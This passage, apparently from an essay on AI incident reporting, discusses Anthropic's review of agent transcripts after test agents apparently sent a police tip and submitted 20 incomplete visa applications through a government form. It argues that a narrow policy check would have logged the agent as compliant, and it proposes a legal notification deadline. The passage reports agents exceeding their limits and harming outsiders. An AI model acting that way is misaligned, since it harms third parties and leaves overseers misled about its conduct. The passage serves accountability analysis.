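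Anthropic had trouble finding the right record among a huge number, and signing each one would not have made the search easier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a related review that covered roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer reading. An earlier and much smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

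A signed policy check might have made the tip look acceptable. Novaknown reports that the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not forbid forms in general. A program that checked only whether forms were banned would have recorded that the agent followed its rules.

If someone had noticed the police tip in July, Anthropic might have stopped the tests before August and prevented further incidents. Citing other news reports, Novaknown writes that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, 19 of them in August.

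Signed evidence would have done little to reduce the last nine days of delay. Anthropic explained that it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review, and a receipt might have shortened that review slightly. But the police could have searched their own records for the tip before the review ended, so they needed Anthropic to have a deadline for notifying them.

Companies in a federation can set such a deadline for each other, but neither the police department nor the murder victim's family belonged to one. Contracts between the hospital, the laboratory and the insurer also give a misled patient no right to hear about the error. Only a legal duty would reliably cover outsiders. EU data protection law already normally requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to the authority within 72 hours of learning of it. Under the same limit, the Philadelphia police would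 have heard by 1 October, six days earlier than they did.
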